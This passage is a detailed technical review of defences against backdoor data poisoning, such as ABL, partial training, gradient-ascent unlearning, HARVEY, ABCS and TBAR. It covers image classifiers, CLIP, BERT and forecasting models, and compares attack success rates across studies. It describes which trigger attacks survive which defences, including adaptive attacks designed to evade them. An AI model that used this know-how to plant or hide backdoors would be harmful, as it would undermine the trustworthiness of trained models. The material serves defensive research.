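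Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, choose the settings of an unlearning method using a score that a defender can compute. The score averages the model's accuracy on validation images with the share of identified samples whose predicted class has changed. For the patched ships, a changed prediction is a good sign. If half of the suspected samples are clean, however, a changed prediction on a clean sample is usually a new mistake, but it still raises the score.

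### Why a few examples can be enough

In the standard test of ABL, 5,000 images are poisoned and ABL isolates 500 of them. The other 4,500 stay in the presumed-clean data, and the network keeps training on them in the last stage. Unlearning still works, which Li and colleagues attribute to the trigger being tied to one target class. If the network uses the same internal connection for all 5,000 images, weakening it on the 500 isolated images also weakens it on the rest.

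The objective also helps because it subtracts one average from another, which gives both parts equal weight even though the presumed-clean part is 99 times as large as the suspected part. The suspected part is all poisoned, while missed poisoned images make up 9 per cent of the presumed-clean part. If all poisoned images depend on the same connection, the push to weaken it is about 11 times as strong as the push to preserve it. By the same estimate, the ratio falls to 2 when half of the training set is poisoned and to 1.4 when 70 per cent is.

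Li and colleagues tested such extreme rates while still isolating only 1 per cent of CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate after ABL, in per cent:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 13.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 16.1 | 27.3 | 25.7 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.4 |

At a poisoning rate of 50 per cent, ABL also lowered clean accuracy by two to five percentage points, from between 66 and 75 per cent.

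The BadNets patch is the same in every image, and the attack's success rate hardly depends on how much poison remains. The input-aware attack gives every image its own pattern, so 500 examples represent the others less well. Blend's overlay is also fixed, but Li and colleagues suspect that it resembles patterns in clean images. If so, training on clean images may partly restore what gradient ascent removes. The same could apply to the composite attack, whose trigger is a mixture of features from ordinary classes. Its remaining success rate of 29.8 per cent was the highest of the ten attacks that Li and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 at the 10 per cent rate.

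A few isolated examples would probably not be enough against an attacker who plants several unrelated triggers. Isolating the samples with the lowest loss tends to select those with the trigger the network has learned best, so the isolated set might contain no examples of the others.

Partial training can miss much less of the poison than ABL and still unlearn the backdoor, although both use the same objective. Its learning rate is ten times as high on the presumed-clean part as on the suspected part. If each epoch passes once over both parts, one missed poisoned image reinforces the trigger about as much as ten isolated ones weaken it. Gradient ascent would then outweigh descent on the missed images only if the method isolated more than ten elevenths of the poison, or about 91 per cent. This is a rough estimate, since it treats all poisoned images as equally influential, but it suggests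 that the learning rates chosen to protect clean accuracy also make recall more important.

### When even a complete list is not enough

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave the methods every poisoned sample, but no method could undo all the kinds of poisoning tested.

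This result seems to contradict ABL's, but most of these attacks are not backdoors in the sense used here. One makes a model misclassify a few particular test images, and another lowers its accuracy in general. A third adds different random noise to each poisoned image and leaves the label alone. The noise barely affects the model's predictions, but the researchers can detect its influence by checking whether the noise they added correlates with how the model's loss responds to small changes in the original image. These attacks don't create a single connection between a trigger and a target class, so weakening the model's response on some samples need not help with the others.

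One of their attacks on language models does use a shared trigger, a word such as "Disney". *MUBox* (2025), a test suite for unlearning, also includes an ordinary backdoor with 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, all known to the defender. It concludes that the success of unlearning varies greatly with the type of poisoning and its settings. Perfectly separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones therefore does not guarantee that a given unlearning method will work.

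### Unlearning, discarding or removing labels

A defender who has split the data can raise the loss on the suspected samples, as ABL and partial training do. The defender can also discard these samples and train a new model on the rest, as HARVEY does, or keep the images and remove their labels, as DBD does.

Li and colleagues compared ABL with ten other ways of using its split against BadNets on CIFAR-10. They isolated 20 per cent of the data for the comparison, because most of the alternatives fail at 1 per cent, and reported the results at 1 per cent separately. The table shows a selection, in per cent:

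| Use of the split | Attack success, 20% isolated | Clean accuracy, 20% isolated | Attack success, 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL's unlearning | 3.0 | 86.1 | 3.0 |
| Discard suspects, retrain from scratch | 11.2 | 86.0 | 100 |
| Relabel suspects with a model trained on the rest | 21.3 | 84.4 | 100 |
| Discard suspects, fine-tune the last layer | 22.3 | 77.7 | 100 |
| Shuffle the suspects' labels | 30.2 | 83.8 | 99.98 |
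| Discard suspects, fine-tune all layers | 99.1 | 83.6 | 100 |

ABL's figures in the two settings match to the second decimal place, and they also match its main result, which used 1 per cent isolation, so Li and colleagues apparently did not run ABL with 20 per cent isolated for this comparison. At that rate, at least half of the suspected samples would be clean, and their own tests show that high isolation rates reduce ABL's clean accuracy. The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, and unlearning has a very large advantage there.

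Retraining fails at 1 per cent because 4,500 poisoned images are still in the data. Fine-tuning all layers fails even at 20 per cent, when far fewer remain. The network already has the backdoor, and clean images do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the network's response to it, whereas unlearning acts on that response directly.

### The cost of missing some poison

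Research on unlearning usually treats retraining without the problematic samples as the standard. Much of this research concerns people who want their data removed from a model, where the list of samples to remove is complete. Goel and colleagues studied unlearning with incomplete lists. They put a small white patch on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1 per cent of the training set, relabelled them, and gave several unlearning methods randomly chosen subsets containing 10 to 100 per cent of the poisoned images.

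Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the defender had identified at least 80 per cent of the poisoned ones. About 100 unidentified poisoned images were enough to preserve the backdoor. The trends were similar when only 0.2 per cent of the data was poisoned. An isolation method with a recall of 80 per cent would therefore have been useless to a defender who planned to retrain, even if it had flagged no clean images.

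One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), worked with only 10 per cent of the poisoned samples, or 50 images, identified. It measures how sensitive the loss is to each parameter on the identified samples and on the rest, and takes the ratio of the first to the second. SSD then shrinks the parameters whose ratio exceeds a threshold. In the network with the patch backdoor, a few parameters had ratios of around 800, so the method could weaken the backdoor by changing a small part of the network.

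Goel and colleagues also tested a network that had learned to confuse two classes because half of their labels had been swapped. No ratio reached 200 in that test, and SSD did not help. Like ABL, SSD seems to work only when the poisoned samples all depend on the same few connections.

SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) made SSD less sensitive to outliers and reduced the average loss of accuracy in its tests from 5.7 to 1.4 per cent.

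These experiments differ from isolation in two ways. First, the identified images were a random sample of the poisoned images, as a defender might get by checking part of the data by hand, whereas ABL selects the poisoned images that the network has learned best. Second, every identified image was poisoned, while isolation can also select clean images by mistake. Goel and colleagues mention such mistakes as a further difficulty but did not test their effect.

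### The cost of accusing clean samples

Clean samples in the suspected part do more harm in unlearning than in the other two uses. A network trained without an ordinary picture of a truck would probably still recognise it, because it has seen thousands of other trucks. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make this precise for samples chosen at random. If F is the set of samples to forget, the accuracy of a retrained model on F differs from its accuracy on test data by ε or more with a probability of at most

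2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where |F| is the number of samples. In the running example, partial training isolates at least 2,500 clean images. For a random set of this size, the probability of a difference of five percentage points is less than 1 in 100,000. The clean images that an isolation method picks by their low loss are easier than average, so a retrained network should do even better on them. Raising their loss thus moves the network away from the retrained one. In a simpler model that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues could analyse mathematically, ascent sometimes ended further from the retrained solution than the original model had been.

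A network without the backdoor has a high loss on a patched ship labelled "bird", so gradient ascent on this sample moves a backdoored network closer to that state, at least at first.

In a clean-label attack, unlearning can harm the network even when the poisoned images are isolated correctly. A network without the backdoor would label a patched bird "bird", but gradient ascent lowers the probability of that label. Li and colleagues nevertheless used ABL to reduce the success rates of SIG and the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.1 and 0 per cent, with higher clean accuracy than without a defence. ABL isolated only 1 per cent of the data, so the many other images of the target class probably compensated for the damage. Partial training isolates ten times as many images, so the remaining images can compensate less.

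Discarding a clean image, as in ABCS, usually does little harm, and removing only its label, as in DBD, does even less. Zhao and Wressnegger compared these two uses on the same splits by replacing HARVEY's final training with MixMatch, the procedure DBD uses to guess new labels. On average over four attacks, the attack success rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per cent and clean accuracy from 93.3 to 92.9 per cent, but training took six times as long. HARVEY's splits were accurate, so using the isolated images could add little. DBD, however, isolates half of the data, which is too much to discard.

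Unlearning takes the least time of the three because the defender continues with the same network. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 0.56 hours for ABL on CIFAR-10, 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.95 for HARVEY, which has to train a new model at the end.

| Use | A missed poisoned sample | A wrongly isolated clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn | often tolerable if the isolated samples share its trigger | the network gets worse at similar images |
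| Discard and retrain | about 100 can preserve the backdoor | loses one training image |
| Remove the label | as harmful as after discarding | loses one label, with slower training |

Unlearning needs precision more than recall, so ABL's isolation rate of 1 per cent suits it. Partial training also uses unlearning, but with an isolation rate of 10 per cent, which in most of its CIFAR-10 tests would be better suited to discarding the isolated samples.

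### Forgetting the wrong answer without learning the right one

Gradient ascent on a patched ship lowers the probability of "bird" but gives the network no information about which of the other nine classes is correct. As with TR, the attack success rate does not measure whether the network now gives the right answer. Goel and colleagues instead measured how often a model assigns triggered test images to their true class.

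Scrub, one of the methods Goel and colleagues tested, moves a network's predictions on the identified samples away from their original values, while training on the remaining data to preserve the network's other abilities. It did poorly against the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 when some of the poisoned samples were unknown. On medical images with only two classes, it did well even when the defender knew only a small share of the poisoned samples. The researchers had expected this, because moving a prediction away from the wrong class leaves only the correct one.

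With ten classes, the network has to identify the right one from the image itself. It may well succeed if the backdoor has only overridden its ability to recognise ships, but too much gradient ascent can push a patched ship towards any class other than "bird". Like Li and Gao, Li and colleagues do not report how often the repaired network recognises the ship.

### Unlearning clean samples to expose the poison

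HARVEY and ABCS use unlearning in reverse, on clean samples, and then discard the network, so damage to its clean accuracy does not matter.

The ascent must stay stable, because a network whose outputs have become meaningless cannot rank samples. In HARVEY, Zhao and Wressnegger therefore multiply the loss by 0.01 during ascent. The method also raises the loss only on samples that the network still classifies correctly, which provides a stopping point that ABL's objective lacks. Once the network misclassifies a clean image of a ship, for example, the method stops raising the loss on that image.

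ABCS uses softened labels instead of gradient ascent. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that ascent makes training diverge, whereas softened labels give it a fixed target. Training lowers the network's confidence in the original label to about 0.19, the target value, so the loss on that label approaches 1.66 instead of growing without limit. The original label also keeps the highest target probability, so the network does not have to learn a wrong answer.

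When Zhao and Wressnegger softened the labels too little, more poisoned images remained in the selected data and the attack success rate rose, particularly for WaNet.

The reversed use also changes which mistakes do the most harm. ABL applies ascent to a small group that should contain only poisoned samples, while HARVEY applies it to a large group that is mostly clean from the start because most of the training set is clean. A few poisoned images in that group will slightly weaken the reference model's response to the trigger, but the model relearns the trigger from the suspicious samples in the next round.

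### Unlearning without the poisoned samples

A defender who has a backdoored model but not its training data cannot isolate the poisoned samples, but can try to reconstruct the trigger and make new examples with it. Li and colleagues reconstructed trigger patterns with Neural Cleanse, added them to 500 clean images, and raised the loss on the label that the model then predicted. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent for BadNets, 5.3 for Trojan, 1.2 for Blend and 3.2 for SIG. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points for BadNets and by 3.6 for SIG.

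For Blend, the result is much better than the 16 per cent that ABL achieved with isolated training images. The reconstructed pattern does not have to match the attacker's overlay, as long as the model responds to both in the same way. Unlike ABL, this approach requires clean images.

A related idea is to search for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that misleads a model on many different images. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Zeng and colleagues with using such perturbations to remove backdoors in 2022. A defender who adds the perturbation to clean images knows the images' true labels, so can train the model towards the right answer instead of only away from the wrong one.

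Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, locate the backdoor in the model's parameters. Their method, TBAR, begins by making the backdoor stronger. It trains the backdoored model a little further on images that carry the trigger and the target label, and records how each parameter changes. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

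θ_clean = θ_b − α(θ_b+t − θ_b)

Here θ_b is the backdoored model's parameters, θ_b+t is the parameters after the extra training, and α is the step size. If the extra training raises a parameter from 0.50 to 0.56 and α is 3, TBAR sets it to 0.50 − 3 × 0.06 = 0.32. Ascent computes a new direction after every update and can drift away from the backdoor. TBAR fixes the direction once, using ordinary training with a bounded loss, so the defender has to choose only α, using some validation images.

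The researchers planted backdoors in CLIP by training it further on 500,000 images with captions. They then removed each backdoor with 1,500 triggered examples, or with a trigger that an existing tool, DECREE, had reconstructed from the model. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet followed by the attack success rate, in per cent:

| Model | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 61.7 / 84.5 | 61.4 / 99.7 | 61.3 / 93.1 |
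| Ascent, true trigger | 59.9 / 8.0 | 59.9 / 0.01 | 58.7 / 0.04 |
| TBAR, true trigger | 59.3 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 0.09 | 60.1 / 0.05 |
| Ascent, reconstructed trigger | 60.4 / 8.3 | 56.9 / 76.4 | 60.2 / 35.7 |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | 60.3 / 0.3 | 55.6 / 0.9 | 56.9 / 0.6 |

With the true trigger, one or two epochs of gradient ascent worked about as well as TBAR, but continuing often reduced clean accuracy sharply. So choosing when to stop is a problem even when every example is poisoned. With a reconstructed trigger, ascent often left much of the backdoor in place.

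Abdelraheem and colleagues contrast the success of ascent here with the failures that Pawelczyk and colleagues found in smaller models. They suggest that large pretrained models store a backdoor and the clean task in largely separate directions of their parameters, which would make it easier to remove one without the other. Their tests support this for CLIP and some other pretrained models. A small network trained from scratch on poisoned data, as in most isolation research, may not separate the two as well.

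Two further results bear on how good an isolated set has to be. Using more triggered examples did not clearly improve TBAR, which is consistent with ABL's success with few samples. The parameter change computed from one model also worked on another model with the same trigger but a different target class. In that test, it reduced the success rate of the BadNets trigger from 91 to 1 per cent, although accuracy dropped by more than five points. The change apparently captures the model's response to the trigger more than the specific target label.

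Reconstruction fails if the search cannot find the trigger. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, an attack with a patch optimised for CLIP, so Abdelraheem and colleagues could not use it against that attack. With real triggered examples, TBAR reduced BadCLIP's success rate on a larger version of CLIP from almost 100 to 0.1 per cent. A defender who has the training data could try to isolate such examples, since even a few poisoned samples contain the attacker's trigger. The researchers did not test TBAR with an isolated set, in which clean images mixed in with the poisoned ones would add part of the ordinary task to the change that TBAR subtracts.

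## How well do these methods hold up in later tests?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Five comparisons from 2025 and 2026 apply the same tests to several defences, although the designers of a competing method ran three of them. None of the five includes partial training, so they provide only indirect evidence about it, from methods that share its assumptions, especially ABL.

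### Eight attacks on six defences

Zhao and Wressnegger compared ABCS with five other defences that need no clean images. They poisoned 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 with each of eight attacks, trained a ResNet-18, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. One of the attacks, ISSBA, hides a different invisible pattern in every image. One of the defences, CBD, trains a first network briefly so that it picks up the trigger, then trains a second network to rely on different features.

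The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent, followed by the standard deviation where that exceeds ten points. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.

| Attack | ABL | DBD | CBD | V&B | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4 | 2.2 | 20.2 ± 42 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Blend | 35.0 ± 38 | 7.3 | 47.2 ± 28 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Label-consistent | 1.5 | 3.9 | 14.7 ± 33 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
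| Input-aware | 3.1 | 99.8 | 8.4 | 13.9 ± 29 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| WaNet | 60.0 ± 49 | 2.4 | 48.2 ± 43 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| ISSBA | 1.0 | 10.9 | 83.1 ± 35 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Low-frequency | 41.4 ± 51 | 96.7 | 69.4 ± 27 | 57.3 ± 42 | 39.6 ± 51 | 3.0 |
| Adaptive Blend | 62.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 | 96.0 | 75.4 | 5.7 |
| **Average** | 25.6 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 1.8 |
| **Worst** | 62.4 | 99.8 | 83.1 | 96.0 | 75.4 | 5.7 |

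Every defence except ABCS has at least one attack that succeeds against it more than half of the time. Adaptive Blend succeeds that often against four of them. Attacks like Adaptive Blend weaken or vary the link between trigger and label, much as cover samples do, so the network learns the trigger more slowly.

DBD is the exception, with 6 per cent. It looks for images whose labels contradict their content and does not need the network to learn the trigger early, so an attacker gains less by slowing that learning. But DBD fails almost completely against the input-aware and low-frequency attacks, which ABCS withstands easily.

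Zhao and Wressnegger were testing their own method, and they chose the attacks. However, HARVEY is also theirs, and the comparison reveals failures that their 2025 tests missed because those tests included neither Adaptive Blend nor the low-frequency attack. They ran the rival defences with default settings. For CBD, they tried several training lengths and kept the result with the highest clean accuracy. A defender could do the same, but this selection does not favour removing the trigger.

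The pattern changes on GTSRB, the set of traffic signs, where ABL reduced the success rate of Adaptive Blend to 0.2 per cent, the best result of the six methods, while DBD left it at 80 per cent. Against BadNets, the simplest attack, ABL left an average success rate of 53 per cent, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Traffic signs are easy to classify, so a network may learn many clean signs as quickly as the patch. V&B had stopped Blend on CIFAR-10, but here Blend succeeded 98 per cent of the time. HARVEY again failed only against the low-frequency attack and Adaptive Blend, with success rates of 99.8 and 96.7 per cent. The highest success rate after ABCS was 7.9 per cent.

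An attacker who knows how ABCS works has options besides random labels. When the attacker chose which images to poison with the ABCS score in mind, Adaptive Blend succeeded 12 per cent of the time and the low-frequency attack 8 per cent. Dividing the poison among four triggers hardly helped, as none succeeded more than 2.1 per cent of the time.

A few verified images help a lot. ASD, which starts from ten clean images per class, had an average attack success rate of 8.8 per cent over the same eight attacks, lower than any of the five other methods in the table. Adaptive Blend still succeeded 35 per cent of the time, so the clean images did not solve the problem of slowly learned triggers.

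### A defender has only one run

With ABL as the defence, WaNet's attack success rate averaged 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 49 points. As with HARVEY and the low-frequency attack, this spread means that the attack succeeded almost completely in some runs, here about three of five, and failed in the others. With the same data, attack and defence, the outcome depended on the random starting parameters and the order of the images.

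A defender trains the model once and cannot measure the attack success rate, so they would not know whether the backdoor had survived. The share of runs in which it survives therefore matters more to them than the average. ABL fails differently against Adaptive Blend. The attack success rate averages 62 per cent with a standard deviation of only 10 points, so the defence weakens the backdoor somewhat in every run but never removes it.

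Abad and colleagues found similar instability. They repeated one experiment ten times for each of their defences, using the BadNets attack on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

Li and Gao report only one figure for each test of partial training. These figures may mean little, because a single run against WaNet could have made ABL look either excellent or useless.

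### The same attack and defence with opposite results

Published results for DBD also differ by more than random variation within one experiment seems able to explain. In the original DBD paper, the Blend attack succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 after the defence was applied. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 99.9 per cent in 2025. In 2026, they measured 7.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

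All three tests used ResNet-18. The two by Zhao and Wressnegger also share the target class, the Hello Kitty overlay at 10 per cent opacity and the 1,000 epochs of training without labels. They differ in two stated ways:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Runs reported | one figure | average of five |
| Attack success rate after DBD | 99.9 per cent | 7.3 per cent |

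The poisoning rate is the more likely explanation. DBD's original tests also used 5 per cent and found a low success rate. The poisoning rate could also explain a second disagreement, over the label-consistent attack, where DBD left a success rate of 100 per cent in the 2025 test and 3.9 per cent in the 2026 test. The isolation figures in the 2025 paper match 5,000 poisoned images rather than the stated 2,500, so in both disagreements one test may have used 5,000 poisoned images and the other 2,500.

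The poisoning rate cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the 2025 test, again with 5,000 poisoned images, DBD held Blend's success rate to 7.8 per cent on a smaller network, WideResNet-16-1. DBD isolated 91 per cent of the poisoned images with this network but only 42 per cent with ResNet-18, which is worse than chance. ResNet-18's feature extractor had probably encoded the overlay as a separate feature. A larger network can do this more easily, and more copies of the overlay would encourage it.

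The loss DBD uses for its split does not seem to be the cause. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced it with reverse cross-entropy in the 2025 test, fewer poisoned images remained in the credible half, but Blend still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Their 2026 paper does not discuss the discrepancy. Running DBD several times at both poisoning rates, with everything else fixed, would show whether the rate or chance is responsible.

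ABL's results also differ between the two papers, and the 2025 settings were more favourable. In 2025, the researchers tried six thresholds for each attack and reported the best outcome. In 2026, they fixed the threshold at 0.5 because a defender has no way to choose the best one. The Blend attack's success rate after ABL rose from 6.6 to 35 per cent. The poisoning rate was also halved, which may have contributed, but a defender could not count on achieving the 2025 figure in any case.

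### The cost when nothing is poisoned

A developer who applies a defence to every training run will mostly be applying it to clean data. But Abad and colleagues found that most papers on backdoor defences do not discuss how the defence affects a model when there is no attack.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of this loss of accuracy. The researchers train two networks with the same recipe and random seed, one on poisoned data and the other on data with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. They then apply the same defence to both. Any accuracy the second network loses is due to the defence itself, since that network has no backdoor to remove.

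For ABL, the cost on clean data varies greatly from test to test. These are the clean accuracies, in per cent:

| Test | Data | No defence | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 72.7 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 83.4 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026 | Tiny-ImageNet | 62.2 | 37.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 60.5 |

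ABL's designers found almost no loss of accuracy, but no other paper in the table has reproduced that result. In the *TARE* experiments, ABL lowered the twin's accuracy by 33.2 points, but lowered that of the network with the BadNets backdoor by only 9.4 points. This fits the way ABL works, because the images it isolates and unlearns from clean data are ordinary ones. Over several attacks, Xu and colleagues count 41 of 50 twins as destroyed by ABL.

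The corresponding figure for partial training is unknown.

The methods that discard samples, HARVEY and ABCS, lost at most 1.4 points in Zhao and Wressnegger's 2026 tests. CBD lost 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 but 18 on the traffic signs.

### Gains in accuracy that are not gains

The main finding of *TARE* concerns defences that appear to make a poisoned model more accurate. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which lets the network settle and usually adds a few points of accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that training never reaches this stage for three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench. The settings for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP schedule the first learning-rate reduction for epoch 100, but training stops after 100 epochs. The attacks' original code trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and the benchmark shortened the training without moving the reductions earlier.

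The resulting networks are under-trained. A defence that includes some further training, such as fine-tuning on clean images, makes up the shortfall and raises accuracy. In the results table, the defence therefore appears to improve the model as well as remove the backdoor.

To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. They applied three defences to the twins, each with eleven random seeds. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the three defences, in percentage points:

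| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before defence | Change after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never reduced (as supplied) | 91.5 | +1.8 |
| WaNet | gradually reduced | 94.2 | −0.8 |
| BadNets | gradually reduced (as supplied) | 93.7 | −0.5 |
| BadNets | never reduced | 91.1 | +2.1 |

Whether the change is positive or negative depends on the schedule, not the attack. The twins have no backdoor, so the gains cannot come from removing one.

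CGD's designers reported that it raised accuracy by 3.4 points under WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran its program on twins, accuracy rose 2.4 points with the supplied schedule but fell 0.4 points with the corrected one. The claim that CGD improves the model therefore depends on the uncorrected schedule, though its low attack success rates do not.

The error has limited practical consequences. Within one attack, all defences start from the same under-trained network, so their ranking by how much accuracy they lose doesn't change. Of the 48 defence papers that the researchers read in full, two made a claim about accuracy that depended decisively on the affected results. The comparison of ABCS with its rivals seems unaffected, because its undefended WaNet networks reached 94.0 per cent accuracy, about the same as under the other attacks.

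The learning-rate schedule also affects backdoor removal. In the BadNets tests, the three defences removed the backdoor in all 33 cases when the learning rate had been gradually reduced, but in only 15 of 33 when it had not. Papers rarely mention this detail of ordinary training, though it can determine whether a defence appears to work.

### Training time

Ratios of training time are hard to compare between papers because the time for ordinary training also varies. Zhao and Wressnegger report that DBD took 37 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 in their 2025 test, but 12 times as long in a later one. DBD was hardly faster in the later test, at about 18 hours, but ordinary training took 1.47 hours instead of 0.52.

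The same applies to the claim that ABCS takes no extra time. It took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 0.75 times on GTSRB and 1.25 times on Tiny-ImageNet, because the final model trains on a smaller selection of the data. On CIFAR-10 that is about 1.4 hours. HARVEY took 0.95 hours in the 2025 test, nearly twice the ordinary time there. Li and Gao give no timings for partial training, and Abad and colleagues found that only about 5 per cent of papers on backdoor defences report execution time.

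### Larger images and other networks

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and Tiny-ImageNet images are 64 by 64. More than 73 per cent of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed tested their defences on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST. Only about a fifth used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels are rare in these tests. Of the papers surveyed, 58 per cent consider an attacker who adapts to the defence.

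The researchers then tested 16 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used five attacks and four networks, including a vision transformer, which is not built from convolutional layers. The more than 3,000 experiments took over 170 days of computing time. The defences included ABL, CBD and Trap and Replace, and most of the others repair or inspect a finished model.

The main finding is that a defence's success on small images does little to predict its success on large ones. On ImageNet-1K, only MetaSift, which sifts the data before training, kept both a useful accuracy (66 to 80 per cent) and an attack success rate of at most 1 per cent. All the others either left the backdoor working or ruined the model, as ABL and Trap and Replace did. Some defences did not finish within the ten-hour time limit. MetaSift is not a general solution either, because its models averaged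 only about 12 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100.

The type of network also mattered. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7 per cent with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to 51 per cent with the vision transformer. ABL's accuracy fell as the amount of poison rose, averaging 80 per cent on unpoisoned data, 53 per cent at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, and 18 per cent at 20 per cent. The first figure is far higher than ABL's results on clean data elsewhere, but the averages exclude failed runs, so they may cover different mixtures of networks.

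These results probably underestimate some defences. Abad and colleagues used each program's default settings, most of which the designers had chosen using small images, and they acknowledge that tuning might have helped. But a defender would also find it hard to tune a defence against an unknown attack, because they would need to know whether the backdoor was gone.

The newest methods have not yet been through a test of this kind. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports experiments with TR on four data sets and five network architectures, and ABCS worked with three further convolutional networks, where the highest attack success rate was 9 per cent. But neither Abad and colleagues nor *TARE* tested either method, and ABCS has not been tested on data sets larger than Tiny-ImageNet.

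### Text and time series

Zhao and Wressnegger also applied ABCS to the language model BERT, which they trained to classify film reviews. On SST-2, after the defence, attacks that inserted a rare word succeeded 4.9 per cent of the time and attacks that altered sentence structure succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy was about 92 per cent in both cases. The reported attack success rates for SEEP, a defence designed for text, were 7.4 and 10.0 per cent respectively in similar tests. Some of the remaining successes with altered sentence structure are probably ordinary classification mistakes, as in the tests of DPoE.

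ABCS works here, which is somewhat surprising because pretrained language models tend to learn the task before the trigger. The researchers lowered the learning rate for the selection stage and measured entropy over ten epochs instead of forty. ABL failed on RoBERTa because it relied on a single early loss, and entropy accumulated over ten epochs may be less affected when the model learns the trigger late. However, the researchers tested only two triggers on SST-2, and neither was designed to be learned slowly.

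Time series are harder for these methods. A forecasting model predicts the next values from past measurements, such as traffic counts from many sensors. An attacker can plant a trigger in some of the sensors' records so that the forecast follows a chosen pattern whenever the trigger appears. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 defences from classification to this task.

The paper that introduced TimeGuard measured how far the forecast on triggered inputs was from the attacker's pattern, so a higher error means a better defence. On traffic data with a fixed trigger, the error was 17.8 without a defence, 19.1 with ABL and 104.7 with TimeGuard. Part of ABL's small improvement came from making the model worse in general, as the model's error on clean inputs also rose, from 17.6 to 19.6. ESTI, another defence that relies on the training loss, also failed.

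The reason is that poisoned and clean stretches can have similar losses. In one of the forecasting models, their losses became nearly equal within the first few epochs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because the model predicts continuous values instead of choosing a class, and because the training stretches overlap, so many otherwise clean ones contain part of a trigger. The attacker also alters only some of the sensors, and a score for the whole stretch mixes them with the untouched ones. TimeGuard therefore selects reliable data separately for each sensor. A method like partial training, which ranks whole samples by a single loss, would face the same difficulties.

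These comparisons provide almost no evidence about models that generate text. Abad and colleagues experimented only on images, and Xu and colleagues draw no conclusion from their exploratory check with language models. The DPoE tests used a generative model, Llama-2-7B, but the researchers had trained it to classify reviews. When a model writes a whole answer, there is no single target class, and every word has its own loss. A trigger might change only a few words, and averaging the loss over the answer could hide them, much as averaging over sensors does.
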